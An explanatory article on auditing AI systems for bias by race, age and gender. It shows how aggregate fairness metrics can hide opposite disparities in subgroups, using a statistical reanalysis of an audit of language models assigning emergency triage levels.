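# Auditing AI systems by race and age: how overall fairness metrics can hide opposite disparities in subgroups

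## How audits compare groups, and how a comparison can change direction

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. The auditor picks a decision the system makes, such as which job applicants get an interview or how urgently a patient needs a doctor. The auditor compares the results for people who differ in race, age, sex or another protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination. Academic researchers audit published models, companies audit their own products, and a few laws require audits.

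Every audit starts with a choice of groups. An auditor interested in race and age can split people by race and then, separately, by age, or can cross the two attributes into cells such as young Black applicants, older Black applicants and young white applicants. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) calls fairness between groups that share a single attribute "marginal" and fairness between cells, such as white women older than 60, "intersectional".

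A system can treat groups equally on each attribute taken alone and still treat combinations of attributes very unequally. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. In an imaginary population, half the people are Black and half white, half are men and half women, and race is unrelated to gender. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into yes and no, gives a yes only to Black men and white women. Men and women each get a yes 50% of the time, as do Black people and white people, but the rate is 100% for Black men and zero for Black women. The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied ordinary machine-learning methods to real data.

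Crossing attributes such as race and age produces more groups, with fewer people in each. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed 1,505 photographs of faces to AI models that answer questions about images. Two genders, five racial categories and three age bands make 30 groups. Only 110 of the faces belong to people aged 60 or over, and only 83 are in the racial category "Other", so if age and race were unrelated, about six faces would be in both. Khazaie and colleagues reported gender, race and age separately and left the crossed analysis for later work. There is also a logical limit to how finely an auditor can divide people. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it got wrong, so an auditor who defines groups after seeing the errors will always find one that was treated unfairly.

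### The basic measures

Suppose a screening program passes 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 18 of 40 from group B. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, is 60% for A and 45% for B. The parity difference is the gap between the two rates, here 15 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so it can't exceed 1. For B it is 45/60, or 0.75.

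In US employment practice, the threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, set out in federal guidelines from 1978 (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold. However, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but do not apply to an employer's duties on age.

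The EEOC may rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Ogletree Deakins, a US employment law firm, reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, though none had appeared when the firm wrote. The proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the threshold is also used outside the guidelines. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes it as a typical cut-off in standard auditing practice, which computes a single fairness figure and compares it with a fixed threshold.

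Differences in selection rates may not be due to race or gender alone, because real groups also differ in other ways. An auditor can control for those differences by building counterfactual pairs, two inputs that are identical except for a demographic attribute. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used such pairs to audit language models that assign emergency patients an urgency level. They wrote short patient descriptions from hospital records, then copied each one and changed only the gender and first name, leaving the complaint, vital signs, history and medication the same.

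In a paired comparison, the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the system's answer changes. If 120 of 1,000 pairs get two different urgency levels, the flip rate is 12%. The directional ratio is the number of flips that disadvantage one group divided by the number that disadvantage the other. If 80 of those 120 flips give the woman the less urgent level and 40 give it to the man, the ratio is 80/40, or 2. If the flips split 60 and 60, the flip rate would still be 12% but the ratio would be 1, meaning that the system's answers change with gender but don't favour either one overall. Some flips happen by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and Young and Matthews attribute flip rates under 5% to this. Chance flips should disadvantage both groups about equally, so they pull the directional ratio towards 1.

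### A gap and a ratio can disagree

The parity difference and the ratio of rates use the same two numbers, but they can rank disparities in opposite orders. Khazaie and colleagues counted how often each model gave an adverse answer about a face, for example that a person looks sick or should not get an interview, so a high rate is bad for the group.

| Model and domain | Lower rate | Higher rate | Gap | Ratio |
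|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian, 0.1% | Black, 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Women, 0.3% | Men, 1.4% | 1.1 points | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | Women, 0.8% | Men, 3.5% | 2.7 points | 4.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2, healthcare | Women, 46.2% | Men, 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

The gap grows and the ratio falls from top to bottom. LLaMA-3.2 is by far the worst of the four when measured by the gap but the best when measured by the ratio.

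The ninefold ratio may be unreliable, because one more case can greatly change a ratio of rare events. Six of the healthcare questions had an adverse answer, and the set contained 171 Asian and 353 Black faces. The percentages therefore amount to roughly one adverse answer out of 1,026 for Asian faces and 19 out of 2,118 for Black faces. A second adverse answer about an Asian face would have cut the ratio from nine to under five, but the gap between the groups would only have fallen from about 0.8 to 0.7 percentage points. Khazaie and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

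Ratios also depend on which outcome the auditor counts. If the auditor counts the answers that were *not* adverse, the rates for InternVL3 become 99.9% and 99.1%, an impact ratio of 0.99. For LLaMA-3.2 they become 53.8% and 42.0%, a ratio of 0.78, which would fail the four-fifths rule. This reverses the models' ranking by ratio, but the gaps stay at 0.8 and 11.8 percentage points. Khazaie and colleagues report both gaps and ratios, which seems right, provided that the auditor also states which outcome the ratio refers to.

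### Disparities that cancel

An aggregate metric measures fairness across everyone, without splitting them further into subgroups. The next table shows how this metric can be perfect even when a system treats both groups unequally. In this example, a hiring program evaluates 100 people in each of four cells.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate minus A's | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | −20 points | 0.67 |
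| Old | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | +20 points | 0.67 |
| Everyone | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0 | 1.00 |

Overall, the program selects half of A and half of B, so the parity difference is zero and the impact ratio is 1. But within each age band, one group's selection rate is 20 points lower and fails the four-fifths rule: B's among the young and A's among the old. These gaps appear only when the results are split by both group and age. A split by age alone shows no disparity, because the program selects 100 of the 200 young people and 100 of the 200 old people.

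This is a directional reversal, a disparity that favors one group in some cells and the other group in others. Young and Matthews reported several in their triage audit and call them "local directional inversions". A reversal is one kind of interaction, meaning any disparity whose size depends on a second attribute. If B trailed by 20 points among the young and by 5 among the old, there would be an interaction but no reversal, and the overall figure would at least have the right direction.

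Overall rates can hide these disparities even when they don't cancel exactly. If the four rates stay the same but A consists of 150 young people and 50 old ones, A's overall rate becomes 55% against B's 50%. An auditor then sees a gap of 5 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.91, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the gap within each age band is 20 points.

Biases can also cancel out between features within a model. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group based on one feature and penalises the same group based on another, so that the two biases offset each other in the final predictions. Splitting the results by age would not necessarily reveal these biases. Finding them requires examining how the model reached its decisions.

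### Simpson's paradox

In the table above, the overall comparison shows no disparity. An overall comparison can also show a disparity in the opposite direction from the one within every age group. This is Simpson's paradox, and unlike the result in the table, it occurs because the two groups being compared have different age mixes.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate minus A's | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
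| Young | 400 of 800 (50%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | +5 points | 0.91 |
| Old | 40 of 200 (20%) | 176 of 800 (22%) | +2 points | 0.91 |
| Everyone | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 286 of 1,000 (28.6%) | −15.4 points | 0.65 |

Group B does slightly better than A among both the young and the old, but far worse overall. Its impact ratio of 0.65 would count against the employer under the four-fifths rule. B does worse overall because 800 of its 1,000 people are old, and the program selects few old people from either group. If B had the same mix of ages as A, its selection rate would be 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 22% = 48.4%, which is 4.4 points higher than A's. The difference in ages lowers B's rate by 19.8 points, from 48.4% to 28.6%.

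The best-known real case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Yet women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments the paper shows. The overall rates favored men because men and women had applied to different departments.

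*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) describes the paradox in general terms as a case where one population has a higher average than another overall, but a lower average at every value of some variable. According to the paper, the paradox cannot occur if the disadvantaged group's representation falls at every step up the scale on which applicants are valued. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) shows that when an auditor applies a fixed discrimination threshold, a data set can pass overall while parts of it fail, or fail overall while every part passes.

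Group B's overall deficit of 15.4 points is a real disadvantage, even though B has a small lead at each age. People often dismiss the overall figure in favor of the finer split, which is reasonable when the splitting variable is a legitimate ground for the decision. It is much less reasonable here, because age is itself a protected attribute. The program selects 510 of the 1,000 young people and 216 of the 1,000 old people, an impact ratio of 0.42. Splitting the results by age shows that the program does not prefer A to B at a given age, but that it heavily favors the young. This preference mostly harms people in B, because B is older.

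The answer to this question depends on why the groups differ and on whether the decision-maker may act on that difference, so arithmetic cannot settle it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the related argument that equal model performance across subgroups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data faithfully reflect real-world disparities. When selection has distorted the data, the results for each subgroup may be invalid unless the auditor states assumptions about how the distortion arose. The paper still considers it critical to split results by subgroup, but objects to doing so without a causal account.

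### Why a pooled directional ratio cannot show the paradox

Counterfactual pairs behave differently, and a short proof shows why. Divide the pairs into cells, for instance age bands. In cell *k*, let *a*ₖ be the number of flips that disadvantage women and *b*ₖ the number that disadvantage men. The cell's directional ratio is *r*ₖ = *a*ₖ/*b*ₖ, so *a*ₖ = *r*ₖ*b*ₖ. To get the pooled ratio *R*, add up the flips on each side and divide:

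*R* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …) / (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + …) = (*r*₁*b*₁ + *r*₂*b*₂ + …) / (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + …)

This is a weighted average of the cells' ratios. The weight of each cell is its share of all the flips that disadvantage men. Weights of that kind are never negative and add up to 1, so *R* must lie between the smallest and the largest *r*ₖ. If every cell has a ratio above 1, the pooled ratio is above 1 too. (Where a cell has no flips against men its ratio is undefined, but the same argument works for the share of flips that disadvantage women, with each cell's total flips as the weight.)

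Opposite disparities in two age groups can still cancel out when the groups are pooled. Suppose there are 20 flips against women and 40 against men among the young, a ratio of 0.5, and 40 against women and 20 against men among the old, a ratio of 2. The pooled counts are 60 and 60, a ratio of 1. The pooled ratio is the average of the two groups' ratios, weighted by each group's share of the flips against men: ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 2 = 1.

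A ratio of selection rates has no such protection. Group A's overall rate is an average of its rates at each age, weighted by A's ages, while B's overall rate is weighted by B's ages. In the example of Simpson's paradox, A's 50% rate among the young has a weight of 0.8, while B's 55% rate has a weight of 0.2. The overall ratio is a weighted average of the ratios within each age band only when the two groups have the same age mix. Simpson's paradox then cannot occur, and the only remaining risk is that opposite disparities cancel out. Counterfactual pairs guarantee the same age mix because every patient appears once as a woman and once as a man.

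The guarantee has limits. It covers the direction within one pool of pairs, and it does not extend to a comparison between two pools. Suppose an auditor computes women-to-men ratios separately for patients of race X and race Y:

| | Race X: flips against women / men | Ratio | Race Y: flips against women / men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 108 / 90 | 1.2 | 10 / 10 | 1.0 |
| Old | 32 / 10 | 3.2 | 270 / 90 | 3.0 |
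| All ages | 140 / 100 | 1.4 | 280 / 100 | 2.8 |

The lean against women is stronger in race X at each age, but overall it looks twice as strong in race Y. This is Simpson's paradox again, and it occurs because most of Y's flips come from old patients. An audit can miss this reversal if it splits its directional ratios by race and by age separately but not by both together.

Pairs also measure something narrower than selection rates do. If an auditor swapped A for B in the hiring example and held age fixed, the pairs could show at most B's small lead. They would not show the 15.4-point deficit, which comes from how the program treats older people.

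### How a summary figure loses its direction

Even an auditor who compares groups by race and age together can miss a reversal, because many common measures discard the direction of a disparity. The simplest way this happens is by taking an absolute value. Young and Matthews define their parity difference as the absolute difference between women's and men's rates of high-urgency assignments. Applied to the first hiring table, a measure of this form gives 20 points for both the young and the old, which hides the reversal. Of the five fairness metrics that Young and Matthews fixed in advance, only the undertriage gap keeps its sign. It is the rate at which a model rates women as less urgent than the human reference did, minus the same rate for men, so it is positive when women come off worse. The directional ratio, which they report alongside the five, also keeps the direction.

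When comparing more than two groups, auditors often report the largest rate minus the smallest, as Khazaie and colleagues do. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 50%, 45% and 30% among the young, and 30%, 45% and 50% among the old. The difference is 20 points among both young and old, even though the groups with the highest and lowest rates have switched places.

The impact ratio also hides the direction of a disparity, because its denominator is always the rate of the most-selected group, whichever group that is. In the first hiring table, the ratio is 0.67 for both age groups, but it is B's rate over A's for the young and A's rate over B's for the old. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, extend the idea to crossed groups by dividing the lowest value in any cell by the highest. If the lowest true positive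 rate (the share of deserving cases that a system approves) is 0.5 and the highest is 0.944, their ratio is 0.53. This ratio is useful for flagging the size of the worst disparity, but a reader needs the underlying rates to learn which groups have the lowest and highest values.

Even measures designed for subgroups can hide the direction of a disparity. The one that Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the absolute difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. In their example, the classifier approves no Black women, who score 0.25 × |0.5 − 0| = 0.125, and all Black men, who score 0.25 × |0.5 − 1| = 0.125.

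Auditors can easily fix this problem by using the same reference group throughout the audit and keeping the sign of each difference. With A as the reference in the first hiring table, B's ratio is 0.67 among the young and 1.5 among the old, which makes the change in direction clear. The natural logarithms of these ratios are symmetrical around zero, at −0.41 and +0.41.

Reporting signed figures for every cell does not solve the problem of small samples. In a cell of five people, one decision moves the selection rate by 20 points, as much as the entire gap in that table, so some cells will show a gap in the wrong direction by chance. Ferrara reports that standard metrics often flag violations that are essentially noise in small crossed groups, and that rigid thresholds miss real disparities in large ones.

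## Emergency triage by language models: gender bias that changes with race and age

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, a step called triage. The dominant scale is the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need resuscitation to 5 for non-urgent cases. For the EQUITRIAGE audit, published in May 2026, Young and Matthews had five language models assign these levels to written patient descriptions, each in a female and a male version. They counted a pair as female undertriage when the female version got the less urgent level. The term is a little strong, since the comparison doesn't establish which level was right.

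The descriptions come from records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2011 to 2019. Young and Matthews sampled 9,368 descriptions from 407,428 emergency stays, balancing them across the five urgency levels and eight types of complaint, such as chest pain and trauma. They excluded 22 with complaints specific to one sex, leaving 9,346 pairs. In one pair, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", with the same abdominal pain and rapid breathing. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews drew names from lists of 20 per gender and racial group. The descriptions don't state the patient's race, so the first name is the only direct clue to it.

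### The overall ratios

The directional ratio below divides flips against women by flips against men, so a value above 1 means the model more often gave the woman the less urgent level.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio | 95% interval | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 1.90–2.44 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.19–1.52 | 0.5% |
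| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.98–1.27 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.82–1.03 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.87–0.98 | 63.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash clearly disadvantage women. Nemotron-3-Super slightly disadvantages men, and the intervals for the other two models include 1.

All five models would have passed on two common aggregate metrics. The parity difference in high-urgency ratings (levels 1 and 2) was at most 2.4 percentage points, below the limit of 5 that Young and Matthews had set in advance. They also compared hospital admission rates for women and men whom a model had rated at the same level. DeepSeek-V3.1's largest gap was 1.3 points, tied for the lowest of the five models, although it had the highest directional ratio.

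The last column of the table comes from a "Blind" version of the test, which removed the patient's name, age and gender. The two descriptions in a pair otherwise match, so their blinded versions should be identical and any flip between them should be noise. Yet DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super flipped about as often on blinded pairs as on the originals, or more often. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, by running 500 descriptions twice, and found 2 changes in 499 valid pairs. For the other models, the paper's 5% threshold for chance flips looks too low, and a high flip rate is weak evidence that a model responds to gender.

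The directional ratio is more reliable because noise should cause as many flips against men as against women. About 356 of DeepSeek-V3.1's roughly 1,122 flips went against men. Balanced noise can therefore explain at most about 712 flips, which leaves some 410 against women that it does not explain.

### The ratios by race and by age

Young and Matthews split these ratios by the patient's race and, separately, by age.

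| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.14 | 1.92 | 2.79 | 2.47 | 2.05 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

| Model | 18–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
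| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.87 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 1.66 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.68 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

GPT-4.1-Nano appears to have little gender bias overall, with a ratio of 1.11, but its ratio is 0.77 for Asian patients and rises from 0.80 among the youngest adults to 1.68 among the oldest. Gemini-3-Flash's ratio rises more steeply with age, from 0.91 to 2.13. Taken at face value, the results show the direction of bias reversing between age groups in four of the five models and between racial groups in two.

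Both tables combine gender with either race or age, but the audit never combines race with age, so it has no ratio for older Asian patients or young Black patients. Both tables also cover only the plain prompt, and the results depend heavily on wording. When Young and Matthews told GPT-4.1-Nano to ignore demographics, its overall ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.80 and its flip rate rose to 38.1%.

The audit uses "inversion" in two senses. Its "local directional inversions" are reversals in the direction of the bias, such as the ratio of 0.77 for Asian patients. Elsewhere, "inversion" refers to the age pattern, which Young and Matthews contrast with human cardiac care. The models' bias against women is strongest among older patients, whereas Vaccarino and colleagues found that women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men the same age, and that the gap closed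 in old age.

This second contrast is loose because it compares deaths after a heart attack with urgency ratings across eight types of complaint. A model whose ratio rose from 1.2 among the young to 2 among the old would also show the second kind of inversion, even though the direction of its bias never reversed. Young and Matthews include DeepSeek-V3.1 among the models whose bias increases with age, but its ratio peaks in the middle age band and is almost the same in the youngest and oldest bands.

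### How many flips are behind the Asian ratio

Young and Matthews give intervals for the overall ratios but not for race or age, and they give no counts by group, so the subgroup intervals and counts have to be estimated. Asian patients made up 4.4% of the hospital stays from which the sample came. If they made up the same share of the pairs, there were about 411 Asian pairs. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate for this group was 12.1%, which gives about 50 flips. At a ratio of 0.77, roughly 22 of those went against women and 28 against men.

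The number of Asian pairs can be estimated more precisely from the rounding of the published figures. Between about 320 and 510, only a total of 381 pairs allows whole numbers of flips that exactly reproduce the flip rates and ratios of all five models. With that total, GPT-4.1-Nano would have 46 flips, 20 against women and 26 against men. The conclusions below are the same with either estimate.

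An interval for a directional ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale. If *a* flips go against women and *b* against men, the standard error of ln(*a*/*b*) is approximately √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from ln(*a*/*b*) and converting the results back to ratios gives a 95% interval. For GPT-4.1-Nano overall, with about 487 and 438 flips, the interval is 0.98 to 1.26, which nearly matches the published one. For the Asian ratio, with 22 and 28 flips, it is about 0.45 to 1.4. The Asian ratio is therefore compatible with a strong bias against men, no bias, or a larger bias against women than the overall one.

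If the true ratio for Asian patients were 1.11, the same as for all patients, each flip would go against the woman with probability 1.11/2.11, or 52.6%. In a sample of 50 flips, the observed ratio would still fall below 1 about three times in ten, and at or below the published ratio about one time in seven.

The table also has five racial groups, and any of them could have shown a reversal by chance. If all five had a true ratio of 1.11, and the sample had the same racial mix as the hospital, at least one group's measured ratio would fall below 1 about three times in four. An auditor should therefore expect one apparent reversal in the table for GPT-4.1-Nano even if race makes no difference.

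A direct comparison supports the same conclusion. The estimated ratio is 0.77 for Asian patients and 1.13 for all other patients, a difference that would arise by chance about 20% of the time. The other apparent racial reversal, Mistral-Small-3.2's ratio of 1.24 for Hispanic patients, has an estimated interval of 0.8 to 1.9.

Young and Matthews also highlight the variation in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 1.92 for Black patients to 2.79 for Hispanic patients. The bias against women is clear in both groups, but the difference between them has a *p*-value of about 0.15, even though they are the two most extreme of the five groups. The race table is therefore weak evidence that the size of the bias depends on race, though it is good evidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 disadvantages women in every racial group.

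### Wrong-sign errors

Looking only at statistically significant results does not fully solve the problem, because a significant estimate can still have the wrong sign, called a Type S error. The risk depends on power, the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) gives the example of a test with 6% power, in which about 20% of significant results have the wrong sign. The risk becomes negligible once power exceeds about 30%.

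The Asian cell is close to that bad case. If the true ratio is 1.11, about 50 flips give a power of 6% to 7%. An auditor would rarely get a significant result, and about one in six of those results would suggest a bias against men. Reaching 30% power would take around 760 flips, about 16 times as many as the audit probably had.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calculates that wrong-sign errors also become more common in comparisons of two language models as the test set shrinks and as the true difference between the models gets smaller. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend estimating the risk of such errors after data collection as well as before it. An auditor can do this for any cell by assuming a plausible true ratio, such as the overall ratio.

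*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that Type S and Type M calculations don't help researchers design or interpret studies, and proposes testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. In triage, an auditor might decide in advance to ignore ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. GPT-4.1-Nano's overall interval starts at 0.98, which is below 1.1, so the audit would not show a bias against women large enough to matter. The choice of minimum is a judgment about harm that the audit's data can't settle.

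### Age: a clear interaction

The age bands are much larger than the Asian cell. If each band contains a third of the 9,346 pairs, the published flip rates and ratios imply the following counts for GPT-4.1-Nano.

| Age | Flips against women / men (estimated) | Ratio | 95% interval (estimated) | Standard errors from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 133 / 166 | 0.80 | 0.64–1.005 | −1.92 |
| 45–64 | 181 / 156 | 1.16 | 0.94–1.44 | +1.36 |
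| 65 and over | 184 / 109 | 1.68 | 1.33–2.13 | +4.29 |

Showing that the model's bias differs between old and young patients requires a direct test of the difference. A table like this, in which only the interval for old patients excludes 1, doesn't show that the model is biased among the old and fair among the young. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a tutorial on medical trials, warns against inferring a difference between subgroups from whether each is significant by itself.

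For the youngest and oldest bands, that difference is ln 1.68 − ln 0.80 = 0.742. Its standard error is 0.168, the square root of the sum of the two bands' squared standard errors. The bands are 4.4 standard errors apart, and a gap that large would happen by chance about once in 100,000 times. The ratio in the oldest band is about 2.1 times the ratio in the youngest (interval 1.5 to 2.9). In Gemini-3-Flash, the same two bands are 5.6 standard errors apart.

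So the gender bias of both models depends on age. Young and Matthews suggest this is because the models more readily assume a harmless cause, such as anxiety or muscle pain, when the patient is an older woman, but they did not test that explanation.

The type of complaint could also explain part of the pattern in Gemini-3-Flash, whose ratio is 4.83 for chest pain but only 1.20 for psychiatric complaints. If the older patients' descriptions contain more chest pain and the younger patients' more psychiatric complaints, the ratio will rise with age even if age itself doesn't affect the model's output. This explanation fits GPT-4.1-Nano less well, because Young and Matthews found no consistent link between the complaint and the direction of the bias in that model.

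### Age: a borderline reversal

It is harder to establish whether this interaction is also a reversal. Medical statisticians call a reversal a qualitative interaction and a difference in size alone a quantitative one. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives a quantitative example, tamoxifen, which helps patients with two types of early breast cancer but helps one type more. Under that paper's definition, an interaction is also qualitative if a treatment helps one group and does nothing for another. Gail and Simon, who published the best-known test for qualitative interactions in 1985, require effects in opposite directions. A model that is neutral among young patients but biased against women among old patients would meet only the looser definition.

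Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, quote the statistician John Tukey, who argued that analysts should ask whether they can tell the direction of a difference ("up", "down" or "uncertain") rather than whether two effects differ. For GPT-4.1-Nano, the oldest age band is clearly up, the middle band is uncertain, and the youngest is on the border between uncertain and down. A reversal requires at least one band up and one down, so whether this model shows one depends on the youngest band.

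The Gail–Simon test asks whether the evidence in both directions is too strong to be chance. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, set out the rule, which takes four steps here:

1. Divide the logarithm of each band's ratio by its standard error. This gives −1.92, +1.36 and +4.29, as in the last column of the table.
2. Square each result, which gives 3.7, 1.8 and 18.4.
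3. Add up the squares separately for each direction. The total is 20.3 for bias against women and 3.7 for bias against men.
4. Compare the smaller total with a critical value, which is 4.23 for three groups at the 5% level.

The smaller total, 3.7, is below 4.23, so the reversal is not statistically significant.

The critical value is set for the case that is hardest to tell apart from a reversal, in which one group has a very large effect and the other two have none. The estimate for each of those two groups falls on the wrong side of zero half the time, so neither does with probability ¼, exactly one does with probability ½, and both do with probability ¼. The smaller total then follows a chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables), with one degree of freedom for each group on the wrong side. A chi-squared variable exceeds 4.23 with probability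 0.040 for one degree of freedom and 0.121 for two. The chance of a false alarm is therefore ½ × 0.040 + ¼ × 0.121 = 0.05, as intended. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for the statistics program SAS, gives the same rule for any number of groups. For a total of 3.7, the rule gives a *p*-value of 0.067.

This result depends on the age bands being equal, which they probably aren't. Equal bands would give overall ratios of 1.15 for GPT-4.1-Nano and 1.41 for Gemini-3-Flash, but the published ratios are 1.11 and 1.34. Bands of about 40%, 29% and 31% give ratios within 0.02 of the published ones for all five models. The youngest band is then larger, so its interval narrows to 0.65–0.99, and the smaller total rises to 4.4, just above the critical value (*p* = 0.045).

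Even this result is fragile. A published ratio of 0.80 could have been anywhere from 0.795 to 0.805 before rounding, so the total could be anywhere from 4.2 to 4.7. An auditor who compared only the youngest and oldest bands would use a critical value of 2.71 and find a reversal with either set of bands. None of the hypotheses that Young and Matthews tested concerned race or age, so no advance plan specifies which comparison to use. An auditor who ran the test on all five models would also have to correct for running it five times.

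The other models show little evidence of a reversal. Gemini-3-Flash's smaller total is about 1, because its figure of 0.91 for young patients is within one standard error of no bias. The smaller totals for Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super are below 1, and DeepSeek-V3.1 has no reversal to test. The same test on GPT-4.1-Nano's five racial groups gives a *p*-value of about 0.6.

### How much a negative result means

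The Gail–Simon test often misses real reversals. Boos and colleagues considered a trial with ten equal subgroups and an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. If two of the subgroups have an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction, the test will detect the reversal at most 35% of the time. If only one does, the test will detect it at most 22% of the time.

In one simulation, the ordinary test detected an interaction 77% of the time, while the Gail–Simon test detected the reversal only 4% of the time. The Gail–Simon test's detection rate rose to 54% and 76% in the two cases with large effects in both directions. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* also describes the usual tests for reversals as not very powerful.

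The triage audit also has limited power to detect a reversal. If GPT-4.1-Nano's true ratio among patients under 45 is exactly 0.80, an audit of this size would detect the reversal only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 680 flips in that age group, or roughly 7,100 pairs. Boos and colleagues worried that researchers would find a significant interaction, fail to find a reversal, and wrongly conclude that the variation didn't matter. That conclusion would be wrong here too, because even if the true ratio among younger patients is 1, a model that undertriages women only after a certain age is a problem for older women.

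A trial of cooling patients during brain aneurysm surgery had a similar result. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles report in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* that 69% of cooled men had a good outcome, against 57% of men who were not cooled. Among women, the rates were 64% with cooling and 66% without. The interaction between cooling and sex was significant (*p* = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test did not detect a reversal (*p* > 0.20), since the two-point deficit among women could easily be chance.

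Bayman and colleagues also calculated the probability of a reversal with a statistical model that treats subgroups as similar but not identical. The data raised this probability from 16% to 64%, which seems more useful to know than only that a test failed to reject the null hypothesis. In their simulations, the Gail–Simon test lost much of its power when subgroup sizes were very unequal. This may be a further difficulty for audits by race, since white patients accounted for 58.6% of the stays in the Boston data.

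The choice of effect measure can also determine whether the test result is significant. Held (2024) provides code for the test in *R/gailSimon.R*, with an example from Gail and Simon's original paper, which compared two treatments in four subgroups. The example measures effects as differences in the share of patients who were free of disease after three years. In one subgroup, the first treatment did better by 16 percentage points, or 2.07 standard errors, and in the other three the second did better. The difference in that one subgroup would be significant on its own, but the test gives a *p*-value of 0.088. Boos and colleagues list the effects from the same paper as relative hazards, which are ratios of event rates over time, and the same test then gives a *p*-value of about 0.03.

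### DeepSeek-V3.1 and the role of age

Young and Matthews also tested whether age itself contributes to DeepSeek-V3.1's bias. The directional ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.25 when they removed the name and gender but kept the age, and to 1.00 when they removed the age as well. They conclude that age, alone or combined with the clinical details, accounts for the bias that remained after they removed the name and gender.

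The two figures come from different comparisons, though. The 1.00 comes from the Blind test, in which both texts in a pair should be identical, so the ratio should be near 1 whether or not age matters. For the 1.25, Young and Matthews compared each shortened description with the original, which still had the name and gender. A better test would keep the gender swap and remove only the age. If the ratio then fell well below 2.15, age would be part of the cause.

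### The audit's other limits

Young and Matthews list several limits. All the records come from one academic hospital. The written descriptions leave out things a triage nurse would notice, such as how the patient looks, breathes and walks. Seeing the patient could add bias or give a nurse better evidence than a name, so their claim that bias in text alone is a lower bound on bias in practice does not follow. The urgency levels in the records are also human judgments that may contain gender bias. This would affect the accuracy figures but not the directional ratios, which compare a model only with itself.

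The swap changes both the name and the gender, so either could cause a flip. Young and Matthews tried to separate these effects in two models. Changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.00 in Gemini-3-Flash. They conclude that the two models reach similar biases in opposite ways.

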